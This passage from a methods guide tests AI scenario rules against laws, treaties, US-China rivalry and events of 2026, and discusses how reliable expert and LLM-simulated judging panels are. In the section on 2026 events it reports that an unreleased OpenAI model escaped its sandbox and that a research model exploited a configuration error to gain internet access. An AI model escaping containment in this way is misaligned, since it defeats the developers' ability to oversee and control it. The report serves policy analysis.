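| Adoption grows slowly | None | The planner uses AI wherever it pays |
| Investors lose patience | None, although a hardware tax could force a fall | Investment is a result in GATE |
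| The largest run of 2024 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations | Size of the largest run at the start of 2025 | The default is about a ninth of this, and GATE's range stops at 2 × 10^26 |

Much of the gap between the two paths' starting points may come from the early date that the Centre gives Grok 3. The last row matters when comparing the paths for 2030, because the gap could otherwise look like a disagreement about growth.

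If the user raises the training needed for full automation far enough, GATE will probably produce slow progress, but with little investment from the start. Its planner foresees that AI will disappoint, so it never builds the data centres that Plateau's investors pay for and later regret. The record should attribute this disagreement to the planner's foresight, which real investors don't have, and the scenario should stay in the set. An error message may mean only that the inputs are too extreme for GATE's solver to find an answer, so the user should try less extreme values before concluding anything about the pairing.

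## Testing a capability path against laws, treaties and rivalry between states

An analyst can run a simulation with or without a treaty, but finding out whether governments would sign the treaty takes evidence about institutions. Four questions cover most governance states: whether the institution can act before the capability arrives, whether its rule can reach the people it should bind, whether the actors would choose what the scenario has them do, and whether growing capability would change their minds.

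### Laws that arrive after the capability

The simplest test compares the time a law takes to pass with the time AI capability takes to double. If a law takes three years and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, task length will double nine times before the law passes, a 512-fold increase. If task length doubles every seven months, it will double about five times, a 35-fold increase. Starting from 12-hour tasks, AI would reach tasks of about three working years at the faster pace and about two and a half working months at the slower one.

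The three years come from the EU's AI Act, which CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* uses as its example of rules that take years to write for technology that changes in months. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. But a scenario usually depends on when someone can enforce a rule. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began only in August 2026. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start that month, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems.

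| Step | Months after the proposal | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | 39 | 10 | 6 |
| The Commission can fine general-purpose providers | 63 | 16 | 9 |
| The first high-risk duties apply | 79 | 20 | 11 |

A scenario in which European employers must follow the high-risk rules in mid-2027 contradicts the current timetable, which postpones those rules beyond that date. The postponement matters much less for a scenario about training large models, because the rules concern how people use AI.

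A law that takes years to pass can be used quickly once it is in force. The European Commission's new powers include requiring a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, so a writer can have the EU act within weeks in 2028, which would have been wrong for 2025. The checker should ask whether the scenario requires a new power or only the use of an existing one.

In the running example, binding limits have to be in force from 1 January 2030. An agreement that took as long as the AI Act would have needed a formal proposal by late September 2026. The American and Chinese presidents met that month and agreed on a dialogue about AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither government announced a proposal to limit training. The January 2030 deadline can still be met, since an agreement proposed in December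 2026 would have about 37 months, only two fewer than the Act took. If governments wait for a major accident in 2028, they will have one to two years.

The date also determines what the limits can achieve. At the four-month pace, AI passes the example's threshold for fast capability in the summer of 2028. A treaty that starts in 2030 can restrict what developers build next, but it is too late to prevent AI from reaching the threshold, so a storyline that relies on it to do so fails.

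Some rules specify what happens if the government misses a deadline. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in November 2026, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would last 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and that developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline. Sixty days is only half of one doubling time, even at the faster pace. But if the agency had too few staff to finish its reviews on time, the law could be in force without preventing any releases. The bill also covers release rather than training, so a developer could keep improving its internal systems during the review.

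### An order three days after release

Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal power they need. Anthropic began releasing its AI model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for vetted users, unless they had an export licence. The Estonian news site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company said it had to switch off both models for every customer. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

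The department acted just three days after the release because export controls already existed and its order named two models from one company. The order lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic's officials had gone to Washington to argue that the government had misunderstood a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards.

This makes a scenario with short, narrow, national restrictions easy to defend, but it offers much less support for the harmonised American, European and Chinese laws in CFG's Decentralised Mayhem ending. Each government might restrict particular models within days of an attack and still need years to agree on a common law.

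The order applied to foreigners, but American customers lost access too, and a British minister said that customers in the UK were affected. A department testing a scenario with high British adoption should therefore check what the scenario assumes about American governance, because a single US order could lower the access score overnight.

### Training limits when the weights are public

The Commerce Department could enforce its order because Anthropic controls who can use Fable 5. Nobody could switch off an open-weight model that way, because other people have copies. Governments can still restrict their own use of such models. The China FIREWALL Act, another bill that MeriTalk describes, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but those provisions wouldn't cover private users.

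In the running example, the question is whether binding limits on training can coexist with open-weight models that are less than six months behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap for 2025 at about three months, which matches the UK government's current estimate. In late 2024, Epoch AI had put the gap at about a year, but it used different measures, so the gap may not have narrowed by that much.

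The case for ruling out the pairing starts with the further training that others can do once a model is published. Suppose the ceiling is 10^27 operations. With the chip efficiency assumed in the earlier power calculation, a 100-day run at the ceiling needs about 58 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Training a published model further with a hundredth of that computing power needs only about 0.6 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply without attracting attention. If the agreement counts every run separately, a group could keep improving a model already trained to the ceiling through small runs, none of which breaks the rule. The developer of a closed model could do the same, but inspectors would know where to look, whereas with open weights they would have to watch everyone with suitable hardware.

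CFG doubts that inspectors could monitor even the largest sites properly. Satellites can find a big data centre, but they can't reveal whether it is training a harmless language model or a system with military uses.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed ceiling on computing power. CFG cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the permitted computing power could match what the permitted maximum achieves today in about two years, and a group with a hundredth could do so in about four. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling to preserve its effect.

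The case for keeping the pairing is that an open-weight model has to be trained before it is published, and training a new model from scratch near the ceiling takes a large cluster whether or not the developer plans to release the weights. CFG's point about hidden purposes also matters less for this treaty than for a ban on military AI, because the treaty limits only the amount of computing. Inspectors could estimate that amount from the number of chips, the electricity used and the length of the run. But they would need records covering several years, because spreading the 58-megawatt run over 1,000 days would reduce its power draw to about 6 megawatts.

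The limits could also slow progress even if they didn't stop every violation. CFG cites estimates that training runs grow four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms raise the effective growth to 12- to 15-fold. If a treaty stopped training runs from growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective computing power would grow 27-fold in three years instead of at least 1,700-fold. Small groups that improved published models would then start from a frontier that advanced much more slowly.

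Existing controls on hardware are under strain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chip maker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. Export controls try to keep chips from a country that wants them, whereas China would have joined the treaty in the running example and agreed to inspections. Even so, each party might gain by cheating, and companies in other countries could help them do it.

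The pairing should stay in the set because the treaty limits large training runs, and inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding those. A scenario in which the treaty also keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading is much harder to defend, unless the treaty covers publication and counts all the computing power that has gone into a model, including earlier runs.

### Does rivalry wait for automated research?

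Enforcement matters only if governments want limits, and rivalry is the usual reason to think they won't. CFG's rule excludes escalating US-China rivalry without automated AI R&D. For the rivalry to count as escalating, both governments must have launched a big project to beat the other to a decisive strategic advantage. A government can meet this condition by spending more than $10 billion, nationalising domestic companies or forming a far-reaching public-private partnership.

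Only escalated rivalry before AI can speed up research threefold could refute the rule. If rivalry hasn't escalated, or if automated research already exists, the rule hasn't been tested.

A limited search in December 2026 found no published measurement of how much AI agents could speed up the whole research process. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models now write their own internal code, but faster coding alone can speed up research only so much. If coding took half of all research time and AI made it instant, research would go only twice as fast. A threefold gain would require eliminating two thirds of the total time, including time spent waiting for experiments. CFG's projections use scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks, which are at best indirect evidence about the entire process.

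AI has probably not reached the threshold, but nobody outside the leading developers can be sure, because a system counts even if it hasn't been deployed, and a company could keep such a system secret.

The evidence on government projects depends on what counts as one. At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. It exceeds $10 billion, but the money was to come mainly from private investors. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025, brings government laboratories and technology companies together to use AI in science. That could be a far-reaching partnership, although its main stated purpose is scientific discovery.

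China set up a state-backed AI investment fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan (a little over $8 billion), just below CFG's threshold. Its 2024 chip fund has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but that fund supports the whole semiconductor industry.

| What counts as a project | United States | China | Has rivalry escalated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion of government money for AI alone | No clear case | Fund of about $8 billion | No |
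| Over $10 billion of government money for AI or chips | About $39 billion for chip factories under a 2022 law | Chip fund of about $47 billion | Yes, if the aim is strategic advantage |
| A far-reaching public-private partnership | Genesis Mission, possibly Stargate | State funds that invest in companies | Arguably |

If only government money for AI counts, the rule is still untested. If chip funds or partnerships count, and AI can't yet speed up research threefold, the rule is already wrong. A $2 billion difference in one Chinese fund shouldn't decide whether a future is possible, so the threshold is a poor basis for an exclusion rule.

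CFG could reply that these projects don't aim at a decisive advantage over the other country. Relations between the two governments partly support that reply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents met on 19 November for the third time in 2026, and that earlier meetings had extended a trade truce into January 2027. But the November meeting followed new American restrictions on AI chips. A yes-or-no variable can't describe two governments that are restricting each other's technology while trying to improve relations.

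Analysts can also test CFG's reason for the rule. By the end of 2026, AI had become a national security priority. The Commerce Department cited national security in its June order, and the House bill would put the National Security Agency in charge of reviewing models. If governments are acting only because they expect automated research soon, that would explain the rivalry, but the rule would still not hold.

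A team that uses CFG's variables should therefore drop this rule. Dropping it while keeping the other three printed rules raises the number of surviving combinations from 210 to 252. In all 42 restored futures, the two governments race each other while people still do most AI research, a situation that a defence or trade ministry would want to consider.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

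The events of 2026 offer some evidence about whether growing AI capability changes governance. What governments announce and what they do need separate entries, because a government can announce a policy in a day and never carry it out.

| Event | Announced | Done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | No frontier training until security improved | Training stopped for 11 days and resumed without internet access |
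| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Companies agreed on dates for the first steps |
| US-China dialogue | Regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents | A US minister said the dialogue existed and the channel was being set up |
| American AI Security Act | Mandatory reviews before release | Sponsors introduced the bill, and it went to committees |

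The clearest changes in conduct came from a company, OpenAI. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that it had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to look for escape routes and had fixed several weaknesses they found.

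Pauses of this length hardly affect a capability trajectory. Even if every developer paused for 11 days four times a year, and progress stopped completely each time, the doubling time would rise only from four months to about four and a half. AI would reach the running example's fast threshold towards the end of 2028 instead of in the summer. A scenario in which accidents lead to pauses fits the record, but the pauses would have to last much longer to turn fast progress into slow progress.

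The White House accord is harder to judge because its first deadlines have not passed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. When the companies signed it in September, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but they only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date.

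None of these steps limits the size of a training run, so the accord fits the running example's assumption of national and voluntary rules. A team repeating the check in February 2027 should find out whether the auditors are working and whether they have published anything. Hiring an auditor would count as conduct, but a company could still ignore the findings.

The US-China dialogue has made less progress than the announcements might suggest. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel, so the agreement doesn't rest on the American account alone. But the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no start date for the channel and nobody had specified which incidents would justify using it. In November, the Russian state outlet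 Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release. A limited search in early December found no report that the round of talks planned for November had taken place.

A working incident channel between the US and China would depend on domestic rules that may take years to put in place. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

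Rivalry continued alongside the talks. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, Xi called at the November meeting for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new American chip restrictions among the threats to the improvement in relations.

These events show that capable AI has changed what governments discuss, but they are weak evidence that it leads to binding limits. AP reports that Trump resists anything that might hinder the AI industry, partly because he sees it as an engine of the stock market. That supports the cross-impact example's negative score for the effect of booming investment on binding limits, but it doesn't show whether the score should be -1 or -3. It is also the view of one president, whose term ends in January 2029, so it is a poor guide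 to a condition that has to hold throughout 2030.

Congress may move in the other direction. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for safety rules for frontier models. It says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Some proposed powers would be very narrow. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that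 no incident reported by the leading developers had caused harm on that scale. Under such a law, the government might be unable to act after an incident that led a company to pause voluntarily.

The first binding limits in the US may instead apply to data centres. Crowell & Moring report that voters in the November elections passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting them. Enough of these measures could slow the growth of computing power without regulating AI capability directly. In the running example they would still fall under "national and voluntary", although they are local and binding. A team working on the US should therefore add a third governance state.

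The record of 2026 supports using a reaction rule in a simulation where a serious incident leads to talks and a pause of days or weeks. A rule where large training runs lead to binding limits a year later is still a guess.

### A form for recording the verdict

Verdicts about governance go out of date faster than arithmetic does, so analysts should record them in a form that is easy to reopen. Four entries are enough: the claim, with the verdict and its date; the mechanism that explains why the pairing could or couldn't hold; the evidence, with conduct kept separate from announcements; and an event that would reverse the verdict, described specifically enough for someone else to recognise it. These are the entries for the cases above, as of December 2026.

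| Claim | Mechanism | Evidence | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible: binding limits in force from January 2030 | Governments propose, agree and ratify within 37 months | Conduct: the AI Act took 39 months. Announcements: talks, but no proposed limit | No formal proposal by the end of 2028 |
| Possible: binding limits with open-weight models close behind | Inspectors find large runs before anyone publishes the weights | Conduct: large sites are visible, but chips have allegedly leaked | Repeated secret runs above the ceiling |
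| Possible: escalating US-China rivalry without automated AI R&D | Governments race for gains they expect | Conduct: chip restrictions and the June order. Announcements: large funds and partnerships | Proof that a threefold speed-up existed in secret before the projects began |
| Improbable: company pauses alone make fast progress slow | Pauses are much shorter than a doubling | Conduct: OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September | Several leading developers stop training for six months or more |

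## Reliability of the judgements and common errors

Two teams can read the same evidence about a treaty and still disagree about whether it could exist alongside fast capability growth. If the judgement depends on who makes it, so does the list of scenarios that are kept. A reader therefore needs to know who judged the pairings and whether other people would have judged them the same way.

### Who judged the pairings

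Published sets often mention a large number of experts, but those experts may not have judged the pairings. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 people from industry, academia and government for its original set and a related paper on AI risks. Experts took part in workshops, reviewed drafts and voted on the shortlist of 13 combinations. The methodology chapter doesn't say whether the experts or the office's staff ruled out the other 19, how many people voted or how close the vote was. The office worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and accepts that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives.

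A small team at CFG judged pairs and triplets of states in internal discussions (the paper by Özcan and colleagues has four authors). Outside experts, 20 by CFG's count, received the first draft in September 2024 and commented in writing and in online discussions. CFG asked them about gaps as well as mistakes, and the second ending of its arms-race scenario shows that asking about gaps can work. But the experts were commenting on existing scenarios, and a gap in an arms-race scenario is much easier to notice than the lack of a scenario for one of the 512 combinations.

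Outside reviewers can also find faults in the definitions. In 2026, peer reviewers' comments led the Government Office for Science to separate labour displacement from adoption, which changed every pairing that involved either.

A workshop lets more people take part in the judging, but only for a short time. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came from a one-day workshop in spring 2025, where the Canadian think tank and Canada's Privy Council Office brought together people from government, academia and business. CIGI calls the findings preliminary. At two minutes each, CFG's 144 pairings would take almost five hours of such a day, so a workshop is better for finding variables and arguments than for completing a matrix.

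Group discussion also creates pressure to agree. Lloyd and Schweizer cite research showing that groups seeking consensus often make worse decisions than they would without deliberating. Dominant members sway the others, and people who know of contrary evidence keep it to themselves. Trying harder to be unbiased doesn't help much, because people are mostly unaware of these pressures.

Separate written judgements avoid this problem. In a 2013 climate study by Schweizer and O'Neill, which Lloyd and Schweizer describe, researchers independently scored only the influences in their own fields. The matrix had 13 variables and needed 1,404 scores. Each researcher could give 108 in about an hour, so filling the matrix once would take about 13 hours of expert time. A team could combine the two formats by collecting written judgements first, meeting to discuss only the cells where those judgements differ,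 and recording who still disagrees afterwards.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

A larger panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose n equally accurate judges each give a score, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The correlations in the table are invented.

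| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 70 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 70 judges together are barely more reliable than 20. A team with 20 similar experts would therefore gain more from adding a few people with different training and sources than from adding 50 more similar ones.

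The AI scenario sets share people as well as sources. CFG's group included Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later co-wrote the OECD's capability scenarios. It also included three people from CIGI, as well as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts CFG uses as an upper bound for training runs. CFG's team and other scenario writers met regularly in an informal network to criticise each other's work. This probably improved all their scenarios, but it makes agreement between the sets weaker evidence than if they had been developed independently.

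CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep commercial interests out, although Kokotajlo had previously worked at OpenAI. This reduces one shared bias but also leaves out people who know first-hand how companies decide to train or release a model.

### Measuring agreement between judges

Neither CFG's account of its method nor the UK methodology chapter reports how often judges agreed. Measuring agreement takes little effort, because two people only need to judge the same pairings separately before discussing them.

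A simple percentage can mislead. Suppose two analysts judge the running example's 24 pairings and each bans three:

- Analyst A bans fast capability with contracting investment, fast capability with binding limits, and binding limits with open-weight models close behind.
- Analyst B bans fast capability with contracting investment, slow capability with booming investment, and booming investment with binding limits.

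They agree on 20 of the 24 pairings, or 83%. But two people who each banned three pairings at random would, on average, agree on 78%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.833 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or 0.24, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Analyst A keeps eight combinations and analyst B keeps six, but only five are on both lists. Both lists exclude every future with fast capability and binding limits. Analyst A bans that pairing directly. Analyst B does not, but two of B's other bans together exclude every future that contains it. Comparing only the final lists would therefore miss that the analysts disagree about why these futures are excluded.

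For cross-impact scores, a team should first count the cells where judges disagree about the direction of an influence. If one judge chooses -1 and another +1, they are probably thinking of different causes and should compare their reasons before anyone averages the scores to zero. Judges who choose -1 and -3 agree on the direction, but the difference can still determine whether the running example has a treaty.

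A team with only one judge can at least set its rules in advance. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, tested 15 scenarios against the published policies of five Australian universities and made all 450 judgements alone, after freezing the rules and documents the day before. Freezing the rules makes it harder to adjust them to reach a preferred answer, but it doesn't show that a second judge would agree, and Poudyal doesn't claim that one would.

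### One language model playing five experts

Ross and Ross (2026) replaced the human panel with a language model in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. They prompted Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write the contributions of five experts on policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and European and global affairs. The paper, which is not peer-reviewed, covers Germany's energy transition to 2050, but a team could use the same procedure for AI scenarios.

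The simulated panel set the scope, chose 15 variables, such as policy stringency and the role of hydrogen, and gave each variable three states. It scored the influence of every state on every state of the other variables, a total of 1,890 scores. It then chose the starting states for 2025 and added rules such as forbidden pairings. The prompts required each expert to take a position on every item and give reasons. The experts were also instructed to argue and not to converge too quickly, but the panel had to end with one agreed answer.

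Each score had a confidence code from 1 to 5 that set how much it varied at random in the simulation. On the scale from -3 to +3, the standard deviation was 0.2 for the highest confidence and 1.5 for the lowest, and it grew by half between 2025 and 2050. Ross and Ross then added two kinds of shock. One changed the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.30, to test whether scenarios stay consistent when the matrix is slightly different. The other disturbed the totals during succession, and part of each disturbance carried over into the next five-year period.

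Across 10,000 runs of the simulation, the share in which German emissions were in line with net zero rose towards 2050, because strict policy, renewables and a stronger grid were scored as supporting that outcome. A second simulated panel, with ten stakeholders such as industry and households, then chose one of four pathways. It was instructed to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, so its choice isn't evidence that Germany will get there. In the chosen pathway, policy becomes strict only in 2045, through a random transition rather than because of the scores. A reader who saw only the finished story could easily mistake that random transition for a conclusion about German politics.

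The procedure still has advantages. Ross and Ross say it can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, and they have published more than 250,000 words of transcripts. Anyone can read the reasons given for a score, change an instruction and run the procedure again. A team working on the UK's six variables could generate all 750 scores this way and read the reasons to find arguments it had missed.

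The five simulated experts' opinions are not independent, because one model produces them all from the same training data and background notes. A mistake in that data will probably affect all five. Telling the experts to disagree changes what the model writes, but gives none of them evidence that the others lack. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the five would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. Using a different model for each expert, as Ross and Ross suggest, would help somewhat, but developers train their models on much of the same text. A team that excludes industry experts, as CFG did, would also have to decide whether a commercial AI model is a suitable judge of AI regulation.

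Ross and Ross don't compare their matrix with one from a human panel. A fair comparison would need several human experts and several runs of the model to score the same cells independently, to test whether the model differs from the experts more than they differ from each other. The cells should come from an unpublished matrix, because a published one may be in the model's training data. Close agreement would show that the model can reproduce expert opinion, but the model would also reproduce any mistakes the experts share.

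### Random changes test sensitivity, not truth

The running example shows what analysts can and can't detect by adding random errors to the scores. When capability advances fast, investment is booming and open-weight models are far behind, three scores give binding limits a total of +1. National rules get the same total with the sign reversed. If an analyst adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.30 to each of the three scores, the total for binding limits has a standard deviation of 0.52. It falls below zero in only about 3% of draws, so the treaty seems to be 97% robust.

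Now suppose the panel scored the boom's influence at -1 when the correct score is -3, which rules out the treaty. The test still gives 97%, because the analyst adds the errors to the panel's number. The test shows that the result holds despite errors of a few tenths of a point, but it can't detect a two-point error that the whole panel shares.

Confidence codes help only if the confidence is justified. Lloyd and Schweizer cite a summary of ten studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. They should have been wrong about 2% of the time, but were wrong 5% to 50% of the time, with a median of 30%. In Ross and Ross's procedure, the same model provides both the scores and the confidence codes, so overconfidence would make its matrix look more robust than it is. A team can supplement the random changes by asking someone who disagrees with the panel to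 fill in the most influential cells, then rerunning the calculation with those scores.

### Six common errors

| Error | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing what is only unfamiliar | The reason is "unrealistic", or only describes the present | Name the known cause that would have to stop working, or restore the pairing |
| Calling irrelevance inconsistency | The reason mentions readers' interests or the number of scenarios | Put the pairing on a separate list for users who may need it |
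| Counting one influence twice | The reason for a score involves a third variable in the matrix | Score the influence again, imagining that the third variable stays fixed |
| Importing one theory of AI progress into every rule | Several rules depend on the same premise | Label each rule with its premise, then recount the survivors without it |
| Screening so loosely that nothing fails | Every candidate passes, often by a wide margin | Mix in some impossible pairings and check that judges reject them |
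| Never revisiting rules after events | The rules have no dates | Give each rule a review date and an event that would reverse it |

People can wrongly judge a future to be inconsistent because it is unfamiliar. Lloyd and Schweizer quote Postma and Liebl, who were struck by how often things happened that scenario writers had left out or excluded as inconsistent. Similarly, as late as 1980, projections of US energy demand in 2000 underestimated how widely people would adopt efficient technologies. Energy had previously been cheap, so efficiency had been a low priority. In a set of AI scenarios, it would be a similar mistake to rule out cooperation between two governments only because they get on badly today.

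**Irrelevance.** In the UK's original exercise, for example, it would be wrong to call the eight combinations that lost the experts' vote inconsistent.

**Double counting.** In the running example, fast capability scores +1 for its effect on binding limits. An expert might lower this to -1 because fast progress attracts investment and a boom makes governments reluctant to accept limits. But the matrix already includes both influences. Counting them again reduces the total for binding limits from +1 to -1, which removes the treaty. When Ross and Ross's simulated panel turned its pathway into numbers, it avoided a similar mistake by letting only the availability of investment determine the cost of capital.

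Two of CFG's four printed rules assume that AI becomes dangerous or strategically important mainly through automated AI R&D. Without those two rules, 336 combinations remain instead of 210. Someone who expects the main dangers to come from the wide use of less capable systems should start from the 336.

One common error is screening too loosely. Poudyal scored scenarios out of 16 with a pass mark of 12, but every scenario kept in the study scored 15 or 16, so the pass mark did not distinguish between them. Poudyal accepts that the screen shows only that the scenarios followed the protocol. Judges can also be too strict. To catch this, a team should include situations that have already occurred, such as national AI rules alongside open-weight models that are close behind the leading ones, and check whether any judge rejects them.

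An old rule can keep excluding futures that a recent event has made possible, even after one scenario's ending is updated to reflect that event. After competitive Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's appeared, CFG wrote an updated ending for its Take-off scenario, with developers spread across more countries. It made this late change without structured feedback from outside experts, and doesn't mention judging the pairings again.

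### The dispute over objectivity

Many of these errors are easier to find when analysts write their judgements down in a matrix. Lloyd and Schweizer consider cross-impact balances more objective than group storytelling, and they distinguish seven meanings of "objective". A method can, for example, be open to public inspection, free of systematic bias, or procedural, meaning that it gives the same result whoever carries it out. Anyone can inspect the scores in a cross-impact matrix, and a computer applies the same test to every combination.

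They apply this claim only to scientific assessments such as those of the IPCC, not to business planning or military strategy. A ministry's workshop on AI is arguably closer to planning than to science, so their argument may not fully apply to it.

Defenders of narrative scenarios care more about surprise and insight. Stephen Millett argues that "a discontinuous future cannot be reliably forecasted, but it can be imagined". Joseph Alcamo, who first proposed linking storylines to simulations, concedes that other people can rarely reproduce a storyline because its writers leave their assumptions unstated, but he thinks a storyline may reflect a more sophisticated idea of the world than any mathematical model. A group writing a story also has to work out how one event leads to the next, which can teach its members more than reading a list of consistent combinations.

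Lloyd and Schweizer reply that formal methods produce surprises too. Schweizer and O'Neill found that the quality of governance had a major influence on how hard it would be for societies to adapt to climate change. Most of the experts in their study had never represented governance in their own models, and earlier climate scenarios had treated it superficially.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of surprise. A matrix can reveal an unexpected combination of the states on its list, but not a state that nobody listed. For instance, no change to the running example's scores would have revealed the American votes against data centres in November 2026. Someone telling a story about a new data centre might well have considered how the neighbours would react. Storytelling is therefore useful before building the matrix, for finding variables and states. It is also useful afterwards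 because, as Ross and Ross acknowledge, a combination can pass the cross-impact test and still make an unconvincing story.

The claim to procedural objectivity holds for only part of the method. Two people who start with the same matrix will get the same consistent combinations, but two panels may fill in the matrix differently. Until someone measures how much panels differ, the method is objective mainly in that critics can identify the judgements they dispute.

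### A checklist for auditing a published set

A reader can answer most of these questions from the published documents. The answers shouldn't be combined into an overall score, because a strength in one area doesn't make up for a failure in another, which is also why Poudyal refused to average. A scenario set with excellent definitions still fails if its central scenario contradicts itself.

1. **Would two readers assign the same states?** Look for a threshold and a date in every definition.
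2. **Do the authors list what they removed and why?** If not, treat every missing combination as possible.
3. **Which removals are real inconsistencies?** Set aside whatever the authors found only improbable or uninteresting.
4. **Do the rules match their explanations?** Apply each rule as printed and count the combinations that survive.
5. **Do the rules allow the present?** If they exclude the world as it is today, find out whether the authors expect it to change or made a mistake.
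6. **Who judged the pairings, and who only commented on drafts?** Check whether the same people worked on other sets that seem to confirm this one.
7. **Did at least two people judge the same pairings separately?** If not, ask two colleagues to judge 20 of them and compare their reasons.
8. **Which results depend on a single score?** In a cross-impact matrix, look for ties and change the most disputed scores by one or two points.
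9. **Do the quantities and dates fit?** Compare growth with automation, training runs with money and electricity, and new laws with the time it takes to pass them.
10. **Do the probabilities fit each other and the rules?** Check the sums, the conditional probabilities and any probability given to a whole story.
11. **What has happened since the authors stopped collecting evidence?** Look for events that break a rule or that no state describes.
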